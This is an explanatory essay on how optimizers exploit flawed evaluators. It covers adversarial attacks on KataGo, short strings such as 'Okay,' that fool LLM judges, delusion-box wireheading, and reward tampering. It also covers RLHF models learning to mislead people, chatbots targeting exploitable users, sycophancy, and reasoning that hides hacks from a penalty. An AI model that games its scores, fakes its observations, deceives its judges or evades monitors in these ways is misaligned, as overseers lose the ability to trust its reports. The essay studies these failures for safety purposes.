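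The argument is strongest for actions that the planner has identified as bad. But a search can exploit an error that nothing in the system has detected. Best-of-n would select a hall of lifelike mannequins if that option scored highest, even if both the planner and the supervisor classified the mannequins as people. Giving the supervisor all of the planner's information wouldn't help, because it doesn't include the fact that the figures are mannequins.

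### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether great skill removes errors like these. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a network that evaluates positions by estimating each player's chance of winning. KataGo searches through possible continuations and uses these estimates to choose a move. The network's evaluations are extremely accurate in ordinary games.

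In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

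When researchers repeated the training against a patched version of the Go program KataGo, they got a different attack. The new attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured it. It won 97.3% of games against an unpatched KataGo that used 4,096 steps of search per move, which is enough to play much better than any human. At 10 million steps per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

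Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go. It beats KataGo because KataGo badly misjudges the ring of stones. Through most of a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

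All of these positions arose through legal moves, and KataGo chose every one of its own replies. By contrast, the search that made an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon could set each pixel directly. Other researchers had made KataGo blunder by inserting moves into the record of a game, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a bad move. The ring attack needs no such intervention, so it is clear evidence that a system can reach an evaluator's errors even when it has to follow the rules of its environment.

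Go is also a favourable case for the defence, because an opponent has few legal moves to choose from and KataGo is trained solely to be hard to beat. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest, which was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. Tseng's group then alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. They also built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of network, in case the weakness came from the way KataGo's network processes the board in small patches.

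In each case they trained new attackers against the defended program. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work.

| Defence | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | Sacrifice of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
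| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to stop known attacks, beating each round's attacker more than 95% of the time. But the attacker that won 81% of games against it had used less than 5% as much computation as KataGo. The defence did help, since that attacker won only 4% of games once KataGo used 4,096 steps of search. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 steps had needed 26% as much computation as KataGo.

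To a human player, all these rings look alike and are equally easy to defend against. KataGo apparently learned to handle the rings it had encountered without learning the general idea. One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that KataGo might almost have the right concept, with a bug or two that more training would remove, or that there might always be another exploit, however many the developers fix. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a full defence. Finding attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

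The analogy with wellbeing is imperfect. The Go attacker was rewarded only when KataGo lost, so its training favored exploiting KataGo's errors. An optimizer of wellbeing scores can also succeed by improving people's lives, and it will exploit an error only if the error yields a higher score or is easier to find.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

If evaluators became more robust as they grew, developers would not have to find the errors one by one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger text classifiers are harder to fool, using two model families with between 8 million and 12 billion parameters. The researchers searched for short strings that, when added to a text, would make a classifier change a correct answer. On film reviews, the search succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of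 the time against the largest. On spam, one family became easier to fool as it grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Two other tasks used human judgements of which chatbot replies were more helpful or less harmful, much like the data used to train many evaluators. In the more modern family, larger models were somewhat harder to fool on harmlessness but not obviously harder to fool on helpfulness.

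Retraining on successful attacks, known as adversarial training, worked at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, but the attacker could raise it again by searching longer. Let D be the computation spent on retraining and A the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. Over the range tested, A grew roughly in proportion to D^s, with s below 1 for every model size. If s is 0.5, doubling D raises A by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubles its computation succeeds more often than before. Larger models took more computation to attack relative to the computation needed to defend them, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually need less computation than attack if this continues.

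Their models had more trouble when the attack changed form. Large classifiers trained against strings at the end of a text still coped fairly well when the string appeared slightly earlier, but classifiers of every size were unreliable when it came at the beginning. Newer methods of adversarial training have made attacks less successful but have not eliminated them. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes training an attacking model and a defending chatbot together. One automated method of writing misleading requests succeeded 45% of the time against the original chatbot and 7% of the time after this training. The success rate of a search for disruptive strings fell from 62% to 25%.

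Reasoning for longer before answering is a more promising defence, at least for some questions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models while varying how long the models reasoned. In one test, the models had to do arithmetic while ignoring a planted message meant to make them answer 42. In another, they had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. In most tests, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although nobody had trained them against these attacks.

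The results were different when the right answer was disputable. The researchers also tried to get the models to help with harmful requests, and an attacking program could often rephrase a request so that answering it was no longer clearly against the rules. More reasoning did little to stop this. Human graders often disagreed about these cases. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and the rules to the law, and conclude that time to think makes a better judge but doesn't make an ambiguous law clearer. Questions about wellbeing are often similarly ambiguous. A model that reasons for an hour may work out that a photograph shows mannequins, but still have no settled rule for whether a life of contented routine without real choices is a good one.

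In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but made them less robust when attackers could access the intermediate reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, so extra reasoning seems to supplement adversarial training more than replace it.

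### High marks for empty answers

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the outputs of systems in training, and those judgments shape what the systems learn. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in this method when one of their training runs failed. They were training a model to solve problems, with a larger model checking its answers against the correct ones. The model in training began to reply with only phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge accepted them.

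The researchers then tried ten such strings, including a blank space and a colon, on many judges and five sets of questions. On average, LLaMA3-70B accepted these empty answers 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 12.4% and o1 6.0%. In one set of school mathematics problems, Claude 4 accepted a blank space as the solution to 57.7% of them. Newer judges may well do better, but these were respected models at the time, and each was given the correct answer.

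Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty answers more than four times as often as GPT-4o did, but ordinary tests would not have revealed this difference between the judges. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Larger judges were not reliably more robust here either. Within the Qwen family, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy and robustness, and the error rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) attributes the weakness to judges solving the problem themselves instead of assessing the answer they were given, a tendency that is stronger in larger models. One of Zhao's tests fits this explanation. When Qwen2.5-72B had only the two answers to compare, without the question, its error rate on grade-school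 arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero.

Retraining largely solved the problem for the known strings. Zhao and colleagues took the opening sentences of 20,000 solutions, labelled them as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted the ten strings only 0.1% of the time, although none had appeared in the added examples. It also judged normal answers as well as GPT-4o did.

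Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, then searched automatically for more strings of this kind and found hundreds. They tested six general-purpose judges on four sets of problems. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string fooled the judge on more than 90% of the problems. The string "Okay," alone got one judge with 30 billion parameters to accept 87% of wrong answers in the grade-school set. The strings were much less effective when the researchers added them to a complete but wrong solution, with average success rates between 0% and 58% depending on the judge. The judge that Zhao's group had retrained was much harder to fool than most, but at least one of the new strings still fooled it on between 2% and 10% of problems.

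### Combining several evaluators

Another defence is to train several evaluators and score each outcome cautiously, using either their lowest score or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement. An error in one evaluator then does little harm if the others don't share it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports tests of both rules, with a gold evaluator standing in for the truth as in Gao's experiments. Under best-of-n, neither rule produced any overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers to choose from, but a plain average did when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the baseline. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a version that needs less computation because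 three scoring outputs share one network. It did about as well as three separate evaluators.

How much using several evaluators helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of five evaluators overrates one state in 1,000. If their errors are independent, all five will overrate the same state once in 10^15. If just 1% of the errors are common to all five, this happens about once in 100,000, or ten billion times as often. Optimizing against all five evaluators will select for those common errors.

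Separately trained systems share errors. Zhao's strings worked against models from several companies. Wang's ring attack, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It also won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at a modest level of search. Evaluators of wellbeing that learned from the same labellers would probably have more in common than these programs do.

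Asking one evaluator several times is an even weaker safeguard. Zhao's group had each judge model reason step by step in five attempts and took the majority verdict. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's error rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### When the corrections arrive

Most of these experiments began with a fixed evaluator, one that is not corrected while the optimizer searches. Gao's curves, the original ring attack and Zhao's ten strings all involved fixed evaluators. There is good evidence against relying on a fixed evaluator under strong optimization, although some judges resisted particular attacks very well.

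Developers can do better by updating the evaluator after each failure. The Go defences and Howe's retraining show that this usually stops the attack in question and makes the next one harder, but does not prevent it. Some researchers expect this to be enough for training chatbots, because they think an evaluator has to be right only about the kinds of reply the chatbot currently gives, and each new batch of human judgements makes a little more optimization safe. Skeptics answer that people may not be able to supply judgements fast enough, especially if nearly every new exploit needs its own correction. Developers could also return the chatbot to an earlier version whenever they found an exploit, which would remove what it had learned from the mistaken scores. This works when failures do no lasting harm, as with a chatbot in training or KataGo losing games, but it can't undo changes a system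 has already made in the world, such as rebuilding a city.

When an action can't be undone, the evaluator's errors have to be corrected before the action is taken. Two experiments come close to testing this. Li and colleagues retrained a judge on adversarial strings they had found themselves, then used each version of the judge to train a small model on mathematics problems. The model learned to exploit the original judge in five of ten runs, mostly by submitting nothing, but exploited the retrained judge in none of ten. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of adversarial training, and a new attacker still beat it.

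The difference is probably due to how hard each optimizer searched. Li's had only half a billion parameters and trained for 500 steps, whereas the Go attacker that won 81% of its games trained for nearly four years of processor time solely to beat KataGo. But a more capable optimizer does not always exploit its evaluator more. When Li's group replaced the small model with one of 7 billion parameters and went back to the original judge, about 85% of the answers the judge accepted were correct, up from 52.5%. The larger model could solve more of the problems, so it had less to gain from fooling the judge. This is encouraging for wellbeing if really improving people's lives is among the easier ways to raise the score.

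All of this correction depended on someone recognizing a failure. The rules of Go determine who won, a mathematics problem has a reference answer, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't, although the tests can miss things. Nothing comparable determines whether a person's life has gone well. The people who label the examples may disagree, and some of the consequences take decades to appear, while the optimizer needs only the score, which it gets at once. Retraining also can't correct a mistake that the labellers share, as they might if they saw only a short clip of the sedated people.

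## Improving what the evaluator sees instead of how people live

A system can raise its score by changing the records of people's lives without changing the lives themselves, as in the earlier example of a care home that plays footage of laughing residents to its cameras. A government does much the same when it falsifies its statistics. This works even if the evaluator judges every record as well as anyone could.

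Suppose an evaluator scores care homes from video of dinner. Among ordinary homes whose video shows residents laughing, 90% have a true wellbeing of 8 and 10% have a true wellbeing of 3. The evaluator gives each of these homes the average, 7.5, which is the best estimate from the video. If the system running a home at 3 switches to old footage of residents laughing, the score rises to 7.5 but the residents stay at 3. More training on dinner videos wouldn't help, because the evaluator already scores ordinary homes as accurately as the video allows.

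Old footage might even score higher than a real improvement, because residents of a well-run home are sometimes tired or quarrelsome at dinner, while the footage can show them cheerful every night. Whether faking works better depends on how hard it is to change the records compared with improving residents' lives, and a system that controls the cameras can change the video very easily.

### The delusion box

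*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gives this problem an abstract form. It splits an agent's world into a *delusion box* and an inner environment that contains everything else. The box sits between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. At each step the agent acts on the inner environment and gives the box a program. The box runs this program on the observation the inner environment produces, and the agent receives the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. In the care home, the inner environment is the building with its residents, and the box is whatever feeds footage to the cameras.

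Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents would use the box. The simplest is a reinforcement-learning agent, which receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1, but first it has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to that, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Refusing is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

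P > 1/(2 − r̄)

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91% if it earns 0.9. Higher rewards for honest work can delay the switch, but an agent that keeps learning about its world will probably become sure enough to switch eventually.

A goal-seeking agent tries to make its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose it can fake the right observations with the box in three steps, while really achieving the goal would take ten. It will use the box if it assigns a probability above 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128, to the box working. The threshold falls as the time needed to really achieve the goal grows, which is a concern for wellbeing because improving a life can take years. A prediction-seeking agent, which tries to predict its next observation correctly, programs the box to produce something easy to predict.

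Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly, because it can't learn anything about the world from output it wrote itself. But it isn't trying to improve anyone's life, so it can't replace a system meant to do that.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that has faked its own reward still has something to lose, so it may not be harmless. They consider a simplified world in which the environment can replace the agent with another that always receives zero reward. In that world, the best strategy for a reward-maximizing agent is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to survive. A care-home system that plays false footage would likewise have a reason to keep inspectors away from its equipment.

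Ring and Orseau's agents need unlimited computing power, and some of the arguments are informal. But real systems have started to interfere with their own evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an incident that July in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught.

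### Scoring a model of the world

One proposed solution is to score what the system believes is happening instead of what its sensors receive. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describes an agent that learns a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, and is scored on the states of that model. Hibbard thought people already work this way, and gave his dogs as an example. They were out of sight and quiet, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He based that belief on observations, but he cared about the dogs themselves, so he had a motive to avoid any delusion that would stop him from knowing how they were.

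Suppose the plan is to play old footage in the care home. A planner that maximizes the score of future video predicts cheerful video and gives the plan 7.5. A planner that scores its own model gives the plan only 3, because it predicts unhappy residents as well as cheerful video. Faking the video gains this second planner nothing and leaves it with less information for running the home. Hibbard's agent learns its model from its actions as well as its observations. This matters because the footage looks real to anyone who doesn't know who is playing it.

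Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, surveyed the proposed solutions and still considered the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. One difficulty is that a system might rewrite the evaluator itself to return 10 for everything. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this from tampering with the evaluator's inputs and gives design principles for both. For example, a system can score every possible future with its current evaluator, so that it gains nothing by installing a more generous one.

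Everitt and colleagues analyze such designs with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. A system has an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to what it maximizes. Designers can therefore look for unwanted paths and remove them. Used together, the principles can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

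None of this guarantees that the score measures the residents' wellbeing. Among other things, the model has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a page on Hibbard's website, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

A learned model can also be accurate about everything it was trained to predict and still leave out what matters. If loneliness barely shows in dinner video, training a network to predict that video does little to make it represent loneliness. Even if the network does represent it, the designers have to find that representation among billions of unlabelled numbers. They could mistake the residents' appearance on camera for their wellbeing, because the two rise and fall together in nearly every honestly run home. If they do, the system will go back to playing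 old footage, even though its model correctly predicts that the residents are miserable.

### When the judges see only part of what happens

Designers could try to use human-labelled examples to separate the two quantities, but people usually judge from records too. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what a system learns from judges who see only part of what it does. These judges form beliefs about what lies behind what they observe, and tend to prefer the option that seems better given those beliefs. Standard training treats their preferences as if they had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns exactly how good each course of action looks to the judges and rewards the system for that.

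Let J be the true value of a way of acting, and J_obs how good it looks, both on average. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overestimates the result, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose training produces behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Its J_obs is then higher and its J is lower, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same situation always produces the same observation, the judge must overestimate this behaviour more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. They call greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*, and they call reduced underestimation *overjustification* because the system has given up some true value to make a better impression.

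A small care home can show both. It has four equally full rooms and four carers, and its inspector sees only the front room. The wellbeing of the people in a room with c carers is 5√c, which is 0 with no carers, 5 with one and 10 with four. The residents do best overall with one carer in each room. The home could also put all four carers in the front room, or have one carer spend all their time writing reports thorough enough that any inspector who reads them knows how every room is doing.

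Without reports, the score depends on what the inspector assumes about the other three rooms. A trusting inspector assumes they are like the front room. A wary one assumes they are at 2. A cynical one assumes they are at 0, expecting that the home has put every carer in the front room.

| What the home does | True average | Trusting inspector's score | Wary inspector's score | Cynical inspector's score |
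|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carer in each room | 5 | 5 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| All four carers in the front room | 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Three carers shared equally, one writing reports | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.33 |

Under the trusting inspector, the home gets its best score by crowding the carers into the front room. This is deceptive inflation, because the score doubles while true wellbeing halves. Under the wary inspector, the home gets its best score by writing accurate reports. This is overjustification, because writing them takes away a quarter of the residents' care.

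If the home has no way to write trustworthy reports, its best move with the cynical inspector is to fill the front room with carers. The inspector gives it 2.5, which is exactly right. Spreading the carers evenly would make the residents twice as well off, but the home would get only 1.25. Lang and colleagues point out that feedback would be correct if the judge knew precisely how the system was behaving, even if the judge could observe nothing. The cynical inspector knows only how homes usually behave, so an honest home can't get credit for being different.

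In this example, a trusting inspector could easily fix the problem by visiting one room at random, chosen after the carers have taken their places. The expected score then equals the true average wherever the carers are, so the home does best by spreading them evenly. This fails if the system finds out which room was chosen and moves the carers there before the visit. It also fails for anything the inspector can't see in any room, such as whether the residents could leave if they wanted to.

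Lang and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. The assistant learned to hide them when the simulated user was trusting enough, and it stopped at the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In a second example, where the user was too suspicious of a silent installation, the assistant learned to produce long logs that the user didn't want to see.

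Developers who know exactly what a judge saw and believed could try to infer the judge's values from the judge's preferences. In the example with the long logs, they can recover those values completely. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so developers can learn only an average value for the two cases from the feedback. By the same reasoning, if sedated and contented residents look alike to the judges, developers can't learn how much the judges would mind the sedation, however many comparisons they collect.

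In Lang and colleagues' four simulated cases, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour. Training that corrected for the judge's limited view produced it in three, though they attribute one of those to luck. They also prove that small mistakes about the judge's beliefs do little damage when the feedback is otherwise enough to determine the values. The mistakes might not be small with real people, since their beliefs differ and nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex situation.

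### Getting a model to report what it knows

The system often has information that its judges lack. A system that runs a care home has to keep track of the residents to feed them and give them their medicine, so its internal activity probably contains a lot of information about how they are doing. People who could read that information would depend much less on the cameras. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, posed the problem of extracting it, which it called *eliciting latent knowledge*.

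Asking the system whether the residents are well isn't enough, because its answers also come from training. Suppose developers train it to answer that question on cases that people have labelled. It could score perfectly either by reporting what its model of the world contains about the residents or by predicting what a person would conclude from the video. The two methods agree wherever the labellers judged correctly, but differ when the footage is false. If a few such cases get into the training data with mistaken labels, training will favour predicting the person's conclusion. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved and noted that a solution would have to translate the model's concepts into human ones.

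*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need labels for what the model knows. It uses two copies of a language model. One turns a snapshot of the original model's internal activity into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from the text alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the text has to carry information about the activity. The rebuilt snapshots captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model seemed to suspect that it was taking a test but didn't say so.

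The texts are not reliable enough to believe sentence by sentence, although the general theme is usually right. Given a passage about a dynasty, a text might include a king who isn't in the passage. Nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly to compare them with the texts, so the researchers had to use indirect checks. For instance, they rewrote some test scenarios to look more realistic, and the texts then referred less often to being tested. They also edited one text so that a planned rhyme changed from "rabbit" to "mouse", and used the difference to alter the model's internal activity. The intervention worked about half the time.

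Goodfire reports that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detect a clear signal when models are *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by a route their developers didn't intend. Such a signal could expose a system that plays false footage while internally representing it as false. It is much less likely to help with a system that has mistaken sedation for contentment, since the system would have no correct belief to detect.

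Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic has moved its research towards tools like these because more capable models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic's production systems already use monitors that work by turning models' internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

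Written reasoning is easier to read, but training can distort it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from the company's safety report. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning.

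Anyone who had judged that run by the written reasoning alone would have thought the problem was shrinking, because the penalty had made the reasoning look better. Cheating itself may be becoming rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. After Google's accident, though, a fall in cheating is more convincing when it shows up in the models' work as well as in what they write about it.

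Developers could make the same mistake with internal detectors by training a model not to set them off. In some experiments, though, training against a lie detector made models more honest when the detector caught most lies and a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Under other conditions, the models learned to evade the detector. Using a detector only to check finished models is safer, but developers who keep training new models until one passes are still selecting for models that can evade it.

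## Human approval as the judge of outcomes

Developers could also have people judge outcomes directly instead of using a learned evaluator. The system would propose plans, and people would approve or reject them. This removes the first term from the earlier equation for a score's error, which is the model's departure from its labellers' judgement. But people may still judge from a misleading record, as the care-home inspector did, and their own standard may differ from true wellbeing.

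How much people approve of a plan can differ from how much it benefits them, even if everyone is consulted and answers honestly. Their approval depends partly on how good the plan is, but also on how well someone argues for it, whether it flatters them and what they have learned to expect from life. Optimizing for approval favours plans that do well on any of these.

Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 plans whose true benefits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each person's rating is the true benefit plus two normal errors, a personal one with a standard deviation of 3 and one with a standard deviation of 1 that everybody shares, perhaps because everybody likes a confident explanation. If one person rates the plans, the top-rated plan has a true benefit of about 1.0 on average. If a million people's ratings are averaged, the personal errors nearly cancel out and the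 top-rated plan's true benefit rises to about 2.3. That plan is still overrated by about 2.3, because the shared error doesn't cancel. If shared errors have heavy tails, or are largest for harmful plans, searching through more plans can lead to a worse choice, just as with a learned evaluator.

### Training that made wrong answers convincing

Asking people about every option is slow, so developers usually collect some human judgements and train a model to predict the rest. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training also makes a system better at misleading the people themselves. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

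One of their language models answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it in two separate runs, one against an evaluator that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments and the other against an evaluator that had learned from the public's preferences between chatbots. They rewarded a second model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

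The researchers then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten minutes per program, and both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Judgements that were mistaken |
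|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. In the first case, people choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The trained model had become better at inventing statistics and at defending a wrong answer consistently. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed simple tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test that its human judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

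Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for real correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often, so the flawed reward seems to be the cause. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, so misleading people this way doesn't take an especially capable system.

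### Targeting the people who can be misled

A system that has information about its judges can treat some differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over several rounds. Other language models simulated the users, because experimenting on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

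When all the simulated users were easy to exploit, the chatbot began behaving harmfully within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It encouraged users who wanted support for taking drugs, and it claimed to have booked tickets when the booking tool had failed. In another experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize those users from background details and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

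The average approval rating would hardly reveal this. If harmful encouragement raises approval from 40% to 90% among 2% of users and doesn't affect it among the rest, overall approval rises by one percentage point, which looks like a small improvement. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also often missed the change.

Safety examples did little to help, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of travelling. The experiment doesn't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, though it suggests a small minority could be enough.

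### Flattery in real use

Real users' ratings can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

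OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

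OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. But users' approval also failed to catch the flattery before release, whatever caused it. Human judgement did catch it, first when the experts felt uneasy and then within days of the release. OpenAI could restore the old model in about a day, but a change to how people live would be much harder to reverse.

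Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how flattery affects people's judgement. In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to make amends. They also rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

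Nobody knows who was in the right in those quarrels. But the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the two groups should have been equally justified on average. Since the groups' verdicts differed, at least one group must have been wrong on average. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of endorsement from that of criticism.

People were poor at noticing the flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants judged the flattering and critical chatbots equally objective. In another experiment, people who believed the advice came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed it came from a person, but it influenced them just as much.

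Cheng and colleagues also found that 11 chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They included GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, both of which are no longer current. Anthropic reports that flattery has been declining from one generation of models to the next but hasn't disappeared.

### How users rated conversations that could harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic and academic collaborators, is the first large-scale study of real conversations that could undermine people's own judgement. The researchers used language models to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, during one week of December 2025. They looked for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.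 Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against their values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. But users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings.

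The low ratings partly follow from the method, because the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and a user who regrets a message can mark down the chatbot that wrote it. The high ratings are more informative, because a user whom a chatbot has convinced of a conspiracy is likely to feel that it helped.

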